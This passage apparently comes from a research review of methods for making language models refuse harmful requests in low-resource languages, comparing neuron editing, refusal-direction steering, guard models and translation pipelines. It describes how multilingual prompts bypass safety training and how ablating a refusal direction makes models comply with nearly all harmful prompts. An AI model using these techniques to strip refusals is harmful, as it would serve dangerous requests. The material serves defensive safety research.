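Changing the selected neurons worked better than changing random ones on all three models, a comparison the Sparse Weight Editing paper lacks. But on Gemma and Llama, random neurons still achieved over 60% of the improvement on MultiJail and over 80% on AdvBench-X. Zhang and colleagues call the gains from random neurons marginal, which is true only of Qwen. Much of the benefit seems to come from training on multilingual refusals, regardless of which neurons are changed.

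If the trained set did include generally important neurons, the comparison with random neurons has a second explanation, because training important neurons should work better than training random ones whether or not they are involved in safety. Training the neurons that matter most for ordinary questions would test this.

Training on English data alone made Llama safer but Gemma much less safe, raising Gemma's attack success rate on AdvBench-X from 8% to 43%. Restricting training to English safety neurons is therefore not enough to transfer refusals to other languages, at least with this selection of neurons.

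In the LoRA row, Gemma and Llama have identical scores on both MultiJail (33.06%) and AdvBench-X (2.66%). Two models from different companies are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal on both tests, so one set of figures is probably a copying mistake. Zhang and colleagues use the Gemma figure as their example of LoRA making a model less safe.

Full fine-tuning came close to the neuron method on Qwen and Llama. On Gemma it must have gone badly wrong, because the model's MMLU score fell from 79.0% to 12.9%, well below random guessing. With the neuron method, Gemma's score rose to 79.4% and Qwen's fell from 85.0% to 84.1%. The paper gives no MMLU scores for Llama, which had the largest safety gains. Its only evidence on over-refusal is a few example conversations. In one, the trained Qwen model still explains how to make a "chocolate bomb" dessert.

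The paper's comparison with MPO isn't quite like for like. Its neuron method reached an ASR of 3.4% on Llama over four languages, against 5.1% for MPO. But the MPO and DPO scores are the ones Zhao and colleagues published, to within rounding, and those runs used 100 training prompts per language instead of 802. The two teams also got different ASRs for the same untrained model in Bengali, 49.5% for Zhao and colleagues and 65.7% for Zhang and colleagues.

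### A better test of low-rank training

LoRA performs much better in *Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Xie also worked on the February paper. The team ranked the outputs of the feed-forward blocks by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts in each of six languages, then kept those in the top 5,000 for every language, which were only 0.12% to 0.15% of the outputs. They then trained LoRA with and without a mask that lets it change only the selected outputs.

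| | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, MGSM (%) | Qwen3-8B, ASR (%) | Qwen3-8B, MGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5 | 47.0 | 16.4 | 56.0 |
| Unrestricted LoRA | 4.7 | 38.1 | 5.5 | 44.4 |
| Neurons shared by all six languages | 5.3 | 46.1 | 7.5 | 58.0 |
| As many English neurons | 6.8 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 45.0 |
| Neurons from any of the six languages | 4.9 | 46.2 | 6.4 | 58.5 |

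Unrestricted LoRA was the safest option on both models. Llama's 4.7% is far below the 33% in the February paper. The slightly different languages covered by the two averages can't explain such a large difference. Poor settings or the copying mistake are more likely reasons.

Restricting the training made the models slightly less safe than unrestricted training did, but preserved most of their mathematical ability. On Qwen, unrestricted LoRA lowered the MGSM score by almost 12 points, while training only the shared neurons did not lower it. Protecting the model's other abilities is probably the best argument for training only a few neurons, since unrestricted training also improves safety.

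The last row casts doubt on the idea that shared neurons are special. Training every neuron identified in at least one language gave a lower ASR than training only the shared ones, with equally good mathematics performance. However, it involved six to eleven times as many neurons, though still under 1.4% of the total. Xie and colleagues didn't train random neurons for comparison.

They also report higher ASRs for the February method than its own paper does. On Llama in Bengali, they report 10.0% instead of 6.0% on MultiJail, and 3.6% instead of 0.6% on AdvBench-X. They don't explain the difference, but it determines which of the two methods does better on MultiJail. The new method's average ASR is 4.35%, slightly lower than the revised 4.41% for the February method but higher than the original 3.41%.

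### Languages left out of training

To test whether safety transfers to languages absent from the training data, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama five more times, leaving out a different language each time. The table shows the ASR in the omitted language before and after training.

| ASR (%) | Thai | Afrikaans | Korean | Nepali | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench-X | 12.7 → 3.1 | 19.4 → 2.1 | 30.4 → 4.2 | 26.7 → 6.5 | 72.9 → 12.8 |
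| MultiJail | 19.4 → 7.6 | 27.3 → 4.1 | 30.5 → 7.6 | 55.9 → 14.0 | 65.7 → 15.2 |

For Korean and Bengali, the paper's table for this test swaps the AdvBench-X and MultiJail starting figures given in its main results. The main results give Bengali 72.88% on AdvBench-X and 65.71% on MultiJail. They are almost certainly right, because 65.71% corresponds to 207 of MultiJail's 315 prompts, while 72.88% doesn't correspond to a whole number of prompts.

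The swap hardly affects the conclusion. ASR in Bengali fell by more than three quarters without any Bengali training data, which is strong evidence of transfer. Adding Bengali data lowered the MultiJail figure further, to 6% in the original paper or 10% in the later one. This test didn't include random neurons either, so it's unclear whether the transfer depends on the choice of neurons or comes from training on five other languages besides English.

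Xie and colleagues tested five new languages at once, and ASR fell more on Llama than on Qwen3. The average dropped from 18.7% to 4.8% on Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% on Qwen3. In Javanese, the only low-resource language of the five, Qwen3's ASR fell from 15.2% to 11.1%.

### Models that also see images

In July 2026, Shi and colleagues extended the approach to models that accept images. They selected feed-forward neurons that respond to both dangerous images and dangerous text, in English and at least one other language. They then trained only these neurons, about 0.03% of the model, on English data alone.

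In this experiment, training only the selected neurons worked better than training more of the model. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) for dangerous images, averaged over ten languages, from 23.6% to 5.7%. With the same English data, ASR was 12.4% after training random neurons, 11.6% after LoRA and 13.5% after full fine-tuning. In four languages not used to choose the neurons, training the selected neurons reduced ASR from 23.0% to 5.5%.

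English data worked well here but backfired on Gemma in the February study. One difference is that Shi and colleagues train only the neurons that English shares with other languages, while the February method trains all the English ones. An earlier study by the same group, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), found only moderate overlap between languages, so the two methods can train quite different sets of neurons.

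The July study also tested over-refusal, using 218 harmless questions about images. Gemma-3-4B refused 4 of them before training and 20 afterwards, while Qwen3-VL-8B went from 15 to 14. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised Gemma's refusals almost as much, to 16 and 19, so changing fewer weights didn't prevent over-refusal.

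## Where does the evidence say safety behaviour is stored?

Methods that change a model's weights are based on different assumptions about where its safety behaviour comes from. Researchers can check a consequence of each assumption without using the method.

| Method | Where safety behaviour comes from | What should then be true |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | A preference for safe answers over unsafe ones | Strengthening the preference makes a language safer, wherever in the model it arises |
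| MLC | A representation of the prompt that languages share | The model refuses a harmful prompt once it represents it like the English version |
| LASA | A middle layer that groups prompts by meaning | That layer separates harmful from harmless prompts even in languages where the model complies |
| Soteria | Attention heads that handle a given language | Editing one language's heads mainly affects that language |
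| Sparse Weight Editing and safety-neuron training | A small number of neurons | Changing other neurons has little effect |

MPO involves no assumption about where safety behaviour is stored, so studies of a model's internals can hardly refute it. The other methods' assumptions are easier to test, and five studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to them. None was designed to support a method in the table, although one proposes its own repair.

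### One refusal direction for many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether refusal works the same way in every language. The researchers built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by using Google Translate to put harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They calculated each language's refusal direction by subtracting the model's average hidden state for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones. They then removed or strengthened this direction while the model ran, and counted how many of 572 harmful prompts it complied with in each language.

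Removing the English direction made models from four families comply far more often in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in almost all cases. Strengthening a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The directions of different languages were roughly parallel.

The last step from a harmful request to a refusal therefore seems to be much the same in many languages. Any safety mechanism specific to one language probably has to act through this common direction.

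The result covers only languages in which the model already refuses. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that a model showed no tendency to refuse before computing each direction, so the directions describe successful refusals. Yoruba was the only language in which all the models mostly failed to refuse. Strengthening the English direction cut Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, while in most other languages compliance fell to zero.

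Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation, meaning that the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts lie too close together in languages other than English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when the two groups are more distinct. The table shows these scores and the share of harmful prompts each model complied with.

| Silhouette score (compliance, %) | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
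|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 (2) | 0.22 (4) | 0.23 (12) | 0.24 (10) | 0.32 (83) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 (10) | 0.24 (14) | 0.20 (15) | 0.21 (21) | 0.29 (74) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 (0) | 0.29 (1) | 0.28 (3) | 0.28 (5) | 0.23 (57) |

English has the highest silhouette score on every model, as the explanation predicts. But on Llama and Qwen, Yoruba comes second, ahead of German, although the models are far less safe in Yoruba. Only Gemma fits the explanation well. The score measures separation in any direction, so the two kinds of Yoruba prompt may differ in ways that don't affect refusal.

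### Languages in which a model seldom refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model complied with after each language's refusal direction was removed.

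| Compliance (%) | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direction removed | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English direction removed | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian direction removed | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir direction removed | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik direction removed | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English and Belarusian directions transfer well, but the Bashkir one hardly affects English. Removing the Bashkir direction even made the model comply less often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and depends on how often the model refuses in the language the direction came from.

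Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, and the confidence intervals rule out chance. The Tajik direction must therefore contain some of the refusal signal. Ivanova also writes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably changes refusal in any language, which is too strong for Tajik.

A direction that doesn't transfer is weak evidence that the model fails to recognise harm in that language. The model complied with 88% of harmful Bashkir prompts, so a direction computed from the average difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts can't have much to do with refusing. The similarity between directions also depends on the layer. Ivanova compared them at layer 30 of 48, where the Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular. Those two were most alike at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik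 and English directions at around layers 20 to 25.

Strengthening the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse many of these requests, even though it almost never does so without this intervention. These results come from one model and from machine translations that Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so the check is weakest for Bashkir.

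### Is harm not recognised, or recognised without a refusal?

When a model answers a question in Sinhala about making a poison, its hidden states may not mark the question as harmful, or they may mark it as harmful without triggering a refusal. The answer looks the same in both cases, but SMO is a remedy for the first problem and LASA for the second.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* provides the most direct test, extending PolyRefuse to 23 languages and running it on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They also refused about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

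The researchers computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages, then scored every prompt by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance (0.5) in all of them. Although they used no Sinhala prompts to compute the direction, a harmful Sinhala prompt usually scores higher than a harmless one, even when the model would answer both.

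The most striking case is Qwen in Amharic, which refused 4% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not distinguish between the two. Yet a small classifier using its hidden states flagged 84% of the harmful prompts.

Harm scores were lower in low-resource languages, which suggested a repair that uses a classifier to detect harmful prompts. The classifier takes a hidden state's position along ten directions learned from high-resource languages, and 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language help calibrate it. If it flags a prompt as harmful, the system strengthens the harmfulness direction while the model writes its answer; otherwise, the system removes that direction. The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

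| Difference in refusal (percentage points) | No repair | High-resource data only | With 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With target-language examples, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 44% to 67% on average, closing about half the gap with high-resource languages. Refusal of harmless prompts rose from 10% to 13%. Llama got worse without target-language examples, as one would expect if a threshold that suits French is too high for Khmer. Calibration on one low-resource language often worked for another. It did almost as well as calibration on the language itself on Gemma, but much worse on Llama.

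The failures that remained after the repair were of two kinds, and their shares differ greatly between models.

| Harmful prompts still not refused | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier flagged it, model still didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 50% |

In nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures, the model doesn't recognise that the request is harmful, at least by this classifier. Most of Qwen's failures happen because the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it, so the paper's title fits Qwen better.

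The researchers then tested the system on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The classifier missed about 5% of them, and only 2% to 3% of those about local sensitivities such as religion and separatism. But the models often failed to refuse these local prompts even after the classifier had flagged them and the system had intervened. This happened for 39% of the local prompts on Qwen and 50% on Llama, compared with 28% and 38% for the whole set.

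There are two reasons to read these results cautiously. First, the harmless prompts were everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so a classifier could do well just by detecting words about weapons or crime. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* found a weaker signal when harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. Second, Qwen scores 26% in Amharic on Global MMLU, about what guessing would give, so it probably doesn't follow Amharic prompts in any detail. A signal that flags 84% of harmful Amharic prompts may reflect little more than their topic.

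The other reason is that the judge counted garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse. A model that can't write Amharic sentences can't write a refusal in the language, so some of the "action failures" may be failures to write Amharic.

### Why one study finds almost no transfer

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* seems to contradict these findings. Its researchers took questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety set, and had native speakers correct and then localise translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts in English, $r^{\text{en}}$, and in each target language, $r^{\ell}$, at layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then calculated how much of the English difference the target language retains:

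$$\text{retained} = \frac{r^{\text{en}} \cdot r^{\ell}}{r^{\text{en}} \cdot r^{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

The result was below 10% for every language and model except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27%. On Qwen, it was 1% for literal Hausa prompts and slightly below zero for Swahili ones.

Harm can be detectable even when the percentage is low, because the percentage measures only the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, and detection also depends on the spread within each group. Suppose harmful English prompts lie on average 10 units further along the English direction than harmless ones, while harmful Hausa prompts lie only 1 unit further than harmless Hausa ones. Hausa then retains 10%. If the prompts within each Hausa group typically differ from their average by 0.3 units, the two groups hardly overlap and the AUC is about 0.99. If they differ by 1 unit, the AUC is about 0.76.

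That can't explain the negative values, though, which mean that harmful prompts fall on the harmless side on average. The choice of data is a more likely cause. The harmful prompts in each African language came from Do-Not-Answer, but the safe ones came from other collections, such as a general translation corpus for Twi. The computed difference therefore mixes harm with the contrast between two kinds of text. Because that contrast varies by language, each language looks less like English than it is.

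PolyRefuse has the opposite problem of making languages look more alike. Its harmful and harmless prompts come from the same English sources in every language, so any difference in style between the sources appears in every language along with the difference in harm. The true amount of transfer probably lies between the two sets of results.

The directions for literal and localised prompts in the African study were almost the same, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996, and the researchers infer that the models understand both but fail to route them to a refusal. But the researchers calculated both directions by subtracting the same average for safe prompts, which already makes them similar. The paper's main example of understanding without refusal is also doubtful. Mistral agreed to help with a Swahili request to find a buyer for stolen goods. According to the text, it clearly understood the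 request, but according to the note under the example, it failed to understand one version and had a limited grasp of the other.

The study also reports that the models have about a 1% chance of starting a response with a standard refusal phrase, and a 0.2% chance in Swahili. On PolyRefuse, Llama refused 39% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen refused 23%. The different prompts may explain part of this gap, but the list of standard phrases probably also misses many real refusals.

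These studies suggest that harmful requests in languages like Swahili or Khmer probably do leave a trace in a model's hidden states. The trace is weaker than in English and often too weak to trigger a refusal. It is still unclear how much it depends on the meaning of a request and how much on a few telling words. The balance between failing to detect harm and detecting it but not refusing also varies by model, so there is probably no single answer for "low-resource languages".

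### Do safety and language share the same features?

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders to study every layer of the same three models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction, ideally with a single meaning. For each layer and language, Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one and the five that best identified the language. They covered eight languages, including English, Hindi and Vietnamese, but no low-resource ones.

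The features that predict safety were most informative in the last third of the layers in all three models. Languages shared these features most in the middle third in Llama and Gemma, but in the last third in Qwen. English shared the least, and its overlap with any other language in the late layers was at most 3% in Llama, 4% in Gemma and 13% in Qwen.

This is a difficulty for every method that uses English as its anchor, and it seems to conflict with the near-parallel refusal directions that Wang and colleagues found. However, the two studies measure different things. A refusal direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas Upadhyaya and Sikdar look for features that predict whether the model's answer will be harmful. Five features per layer is also a small sample.

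Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that safety and language are hard to change separately in some models. On Llama and Qwen, but not on Gemma, the late features that predict harmful answers point in similar directions to the features that identify the language. When they suppressed the features for harmful answers in Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their output in Hindi, while Gemma stayed in Hindi. When they replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, the share of Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen's output, 5 in Gemma's and less than 1 in Llama's.

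This could help explain why several training methods leave models answering in the wrong language. Qwen often replies in English to Swahili prompts after MLC, and Krasnodębska and colleagues saw a small Llama model switch languages after safety training. If refusing and writing English use similar directions, strengthening refusal may also make the model more likely to write in English. This link is a guess, because nobody has yet measured these features before and after such training.

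### The middle layers or the last ones?

The results of MLC and LASA differ on which layers matter most. MLC made the model safest when its loss was applied at the final layer, whereas LASA's classifier did best in the middle layers and much worse at the end.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments measure different things. LASA trains its classifier while the rest of the model is frozen, so the classifier's success depends on what information is available at the layer it reads. MLC changes the model's own weights. A loss at the final layer changes all the layers below it, including the middle ones, while a loss at layer 14 can't directly change the later layers, which could then treat two languages differently again. The final layer may be the best place to apply a training signal even if much earlier layers already represent what is harmful.

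The measurements by Upadhyaya and Sikdar fit this account. Their features predict the model's answer and are strongest in later layers, whereas LASA's classifier predicts whether the prompt is harmful and works best in the middle layers. A model presumably has to compute what a request means before it determines its reply.

The choice of model may also contribute. Bu and colleagues varied the layer in Qwen, while Yang and colleagues varied it in Llama. Upadhyaya and Sikdar report that languages share safety features at a later layer in Qwen than in the other models they studied. The semantic bottleneck that Yang and colleagues measured is also later in Qwen than in Llama. These two quite different measurements both indicate that the best layer depends on the model. If the Bashkir and Tajik results hold up, the best layer also depends on the language, and a method that uses one layer for all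 languages will work better for some than for others.

### Feed-forward blocks or attention?

In the two neuron methods from February 2026, Liang and colleagues look for safety behaviour in each layer's feed-forward block, while Zhang and colleagues look for it in the attention weights.

Liang and colleagues searched only the feed-forward neurons and Zhang and colleagues searched only attention, so neither team showed that the other part is unimportant. Liang and colleagues explicitly assume that a small set of feed-forward neurons can influence safety, and note that earlier studies disagree about which part matters. Zhang and colleagues chose attention because they wanted to study how information moves through the model, rather than the stored facts that other research associates with the feed-forward blocks. The same group has since published two methods that train feed-forward units, and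 those also work. So far, the evidence indicates that changing either part can improve safety.

Zhang and colleagues have evidence beyond successful training. They switched off each language's safety neurons and measured the attack success rate on MultiJail. On Llama, it rose from 31% to 67%, compared with 34% when they switched off the same number of random neurons. On Qwen3-8B, it rose from 20% to 52%, compared with 23% for random neurons. So the models' safety behaviour depends on something these neurons do.

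The evidence that safety behaviour is stored in neurons shared with English is much weaker. Switching off only the shared safety neurons raised Llama's ASR outside English from 35% to 41%, and Qwen3's from 22% to 34%. Switching off random neurons gave 36% and 23%. The rise from switching off the shared neurons was only about a sixth as large on Llama, and a third as large on Qwen3, as the rise from switching off all the safety neurons, though Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable. Most of the safety neurons' effect doesn't seem to come from the ones shared with English.

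### Why a successful edit doesn't show where safety was stored

It is tempting to reason that if changing some neurons makes a model refuse, its safety must have been stored in them. The way a model adds up its hidden states shows why this doesn't follow. Every attention head and every neuron adds its own vector to the hidden state, so the strength of a refusal direction $r$ at some layer is a sum over all of them:

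$$r \cdot h = r \cdot h_0 + \sum_i r \cdot a_i + \sum_j r \cdot f_j$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $a_i$ is the output of an earlier attention head, and $f_j$ is the output of an earlier neuron.

Suppose the model refuses when this sum reaches 4. A harmful English prompt gets 5, but its Swahili translation gets only 2.5, with 1 from attention and 1.5 from feed-forward neurons. An edit can add the missing 1.5 through the attention heads, through the neurons that already respond to harm, or through neurons that contributed nothing before. All three edits make the model refuse, even though the third changes neurons that had no part in its safety. This example simplifies refusal to a single threshold, and there are even more ways to get the same result in a real model.

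Gradient training is good at finding such routes. When Zhang and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons, Llama still got over 80% of the improvement on AdvBench-X, although there is no reason to think safety was stored in that random sample. Soteria also got a good part of its improvement on Llama when it used random attention heads.

The repair by classifier has a similar limit. On IndoSafety, Qwen refused 6% of harmful prompts with no repair, 68% when the classifier decided which prompts needed the harmfulness direction strengthened, and 72% when it was strengthened for all of them. Strengthening the direction can produce a refusal whether or not the model recognised any harm. The classifier's ability to tell which prompts need the repair is what supports the claim that the model recognises harm.

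Switching off parts of a model gives better evidence of where safety behaviour is stored than training those parts does, but it shows only that the model needs them to behave safely. For example, a neuron that helps identify the subject of a question may be necessary for refusal without being specific to safety.

An edit would be stronger evidence of where safety behaviour is stored if it worked much better than an equally large edit elsewhere, and if switching off the same part removed refusals while leaving other abilities intact. The evidence for the attention neurons comes closest to this standard, although training random neurons also worked well, and Zhang and colleagues report no test of how switching off the attention neurons affects other abilities. Sparse Weight Editing still lacks a comparison with random neurons, and Soteria lacks a test of whether editing one language's heads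 affects safety in another. The common refusal direction suggests that an edit to the Bengali heads might make the model safer in Tamil too.

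## How do these methods compare with interventions that leave the weights alone?

An operator who can't edit a model's weights, or doesn't want to, can still make it safer in Swahili. They can translate each message before the model reads it, add safety instructions to the prompt, screen messages with a separate guard model, or steer the hidden states while the model writes. All four methods have the same problem as training, because translators, guards and chat models are weaker in languages with little text.

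### Translating the message into English

A translate-first pipeline uses a translation system to turn a Swahili question into English, where the chat model's safety training works best, and to translate the model's answer back. In a lighter version, the translation is used only for a safety check by an English classifier, and the chat model answers the original Swahili question.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested translating online posts into English before checking them for toxicity. In 13 of 16 languages, the best pairing of a translator with an English classifier beat the best classifier that worked on the original text but had not been trained on similar posts. Translation beat classifiers trained on similar posts in the same language in only three of seven languages, but low-resource languages seldom have such classifiers.

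Translating helped more in languages with more web text and when the translation was better, so it helps least where the safety gap tends to be widest. Chat models used as translators also sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on translation made it refuse less, but could make toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages.

Toxic posts are an imperfect stand-in for harmful requests. A request for a nerve gas recipe can be polite, and many insults have no English equivalent. Translation may therefore work better or worse for requests than it did for these posts.

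### Safety instructions in the prompt

The early evidence for safety prompts comes from 2023, when Wang and colleagues cut ChatGPT's unsafe answers by an average of 42% across four languages by telling it to think in English. The effect varied widely by language. Unsafe answers fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese.

*Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares a written English safety prompt with a trained soft prompt, a series of vectors that the model receives before the user's message in place of ordinary tokens. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model's weights frozen. One term of the loss makes hidden states for the same question more similar across languages, much as MLC does by changing the weights. The table gives the average ASR on 100 harmful prompts in English, Danish, Korean,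 Greek and Irish.

| Average ASR (%) | No safety prompt | Written prompt | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 55.6 | 28.2 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8 | 38.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 23.0 | 2.0 |

The paper prints 7.6% for OpenChat with the soft prompt, but its figures for the five languages average 4.0%.

The written prompt halved OpenChat's attack success rate but made Qwen less safe, mostly in English, where successful attacks rose from 8 to 22. Li and colleagues warn that safety prompts may backfire on models that already have strong safeguards. Operators should therefore test even a sensible-looking prompt on the specific model they plan to use it with.

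The multilingual term in the loss helped most in Irish, the weakest language, where OpenChat's ASR was 33% without it and 4% with it. The soft prompt also helped in Italian and Arabic, which were absent from its training, though neither is a low-resource language. On MultiJail's 315 prompts, successful attacks on Qwen fell from 36 to 16 in Italian and from 26 to 14 in Arabic. However, the soft prompt lowered Mistral's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 29.6 to 25.2.

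Anyone can write a safety instruction, even for a commercial model, but training a soft prompt requires access to the model's weights. The resulting prompt works only with that model.

### Guard models

A guard model labels each message safe or unsafe, and the operator blocks the unsafe ones. The guard never writes answers for users, so its makers can train it heavily on safety without damaging the chat model.

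*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model built from Llama-3.1-8B with about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages. GPT-4o-mini wrote a reason for each safety label and translated some of the prompts. The team fine-tuned the model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning on progressively harder prompts with slang and references to local places, food and institutions. The guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

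MrGuard trained on English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. On MultiJail, its F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, was 97.4 in the trained languages and 96.2 in the untrained ones. Llama Guard 3, an existing guard from Meta, scored 78.9 and 75.3. All of MultiJail's prompts are harmful, so false alarms can't occur and the F1 score depends only on the share of prompts caught, $R$:

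$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

In the languages MrGuard was not trained on, it caught about 93% of harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught about 60%. On RTP-LX, another multilingual safety test, MrGuard's F1 was 91.0 in the languages it was trained on and 86.9 in French, Hindi and Swahili, which were not in its training data.

Results for African languages are much worse. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard on prompts in ten African languages, including Swahili. Half of the prompts were meant to be harmful and half harmless, so random guessing would score about 50. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53.1 or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most others flagged too many harmless ones. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a chat model adapted to African languages, scored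 90.6 on the same task, so knowing the language seems to matter more than being a specialised guard.

Azime and colleagues trained a guard with only 270 million weights that was competitive with far larger ones, but they trained it on African-language data. *CREST* (2025) tries to cover languages without such data. It groups 100 languages into clusters, translates safety data into one or two high-resource languages from each cluster, and trains a small classifier on the resulting 13 languages. The classifier is supposed to work on the other languages because they are similar to these.

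### Steering the hidden states

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $\hat v$ to the hidden state $h$ at some layer while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda \hat v$$

The steering direction comes from languages in which the model refuses well, so steering needs little or no target-language data. It is harder to choose when to steer and how strongly. The classifier-guided repair in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* uses high-resource languages to set the steering strength, $\lambda$. It scores prompts along the direction, then subtracts the lower quartile of the harmless prompts' scores from the upper quartile of the harmful prompts' scores. If the upper quartile is 9 and the lower quartile is 1, $\lambda$ is 8, and steering raises a harmful Swahili prompt's score from 3 to 11.

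Steering every prompt would push harmless ones as far towards refusal as harmful ones, so the repair steers towards refusal only when its classifier flags a prompt. AdaSteer, another steering method, refused 53% of harmless prompts in six low-resource languages when given the same data, compared with 13% for the repair. The repair increased generation time by 0.7% to 2.2%, compared with 3.4% to 13.6% for AdaSteer and CAST, a similar method.

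The need for target-language examples depends on the model, as the results for Swahili show.

| Harmful Swahili prompts refused (%) | No steering | No Swahili examples | 32 harmful + 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.9 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6 | 29.0 | 53.7 |

Steering Llama without Swahili examples made it less safe than leaving it alone. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that steering four models using only English hidden states made them safer in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, with a loss of less than 0.35 percentage points on MMLU. It also proposes a rule for predicting when steering will fail, based on the baseline before steering, which appears to be the rate of unsafe answers. Steering failed when this baseline was below 15%, where there was little left to gain,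 or above 60%, where steering backfired.

Llama fits the rule, since it failed to refuse 61% of the harmful Swahili prompts before steering, but Qwen failed to refuse 77% and still improved a great deal without Swahili examples. The two studies steer differently, so Qwen's result doesn't directly refute the rule, but an operator shouldn't rely on the threshold without testing it.

### Tests that include both groups

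Few studies directly compare weight changes with inference-time interventions. Qin and colleagues compared them using two such interventions. The first steers the model along refusal directions, using the method from the PolyRefuse study, and the second, Self-Defense, prompts the model itself to check for harm. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail for Llama-3-8B.

| ASR (%) | Thai | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese | Average of ten languages |
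|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10.8 | 14.0 | 69.5 | 39.4 | 21.2 |
| Steering | 12.1 | 16.5 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Self-Defense | 42.5 | 28.3 | 14.3 | 6.4 | 15.6 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 1.6 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| MPO | 14.9 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 11.8 |
| Self-distillation | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Self-Defense did better than DPO in Swahili without any training, but it quadrupled the attack success rate in Thai. On Qwen-3-8B it barely changed the average attack success rate, which went from 21.7% to 22.4%. MPO's figures for Thai and Swahili are identical, as are those for Bengali and Javanese, so some of them may be copying errors.

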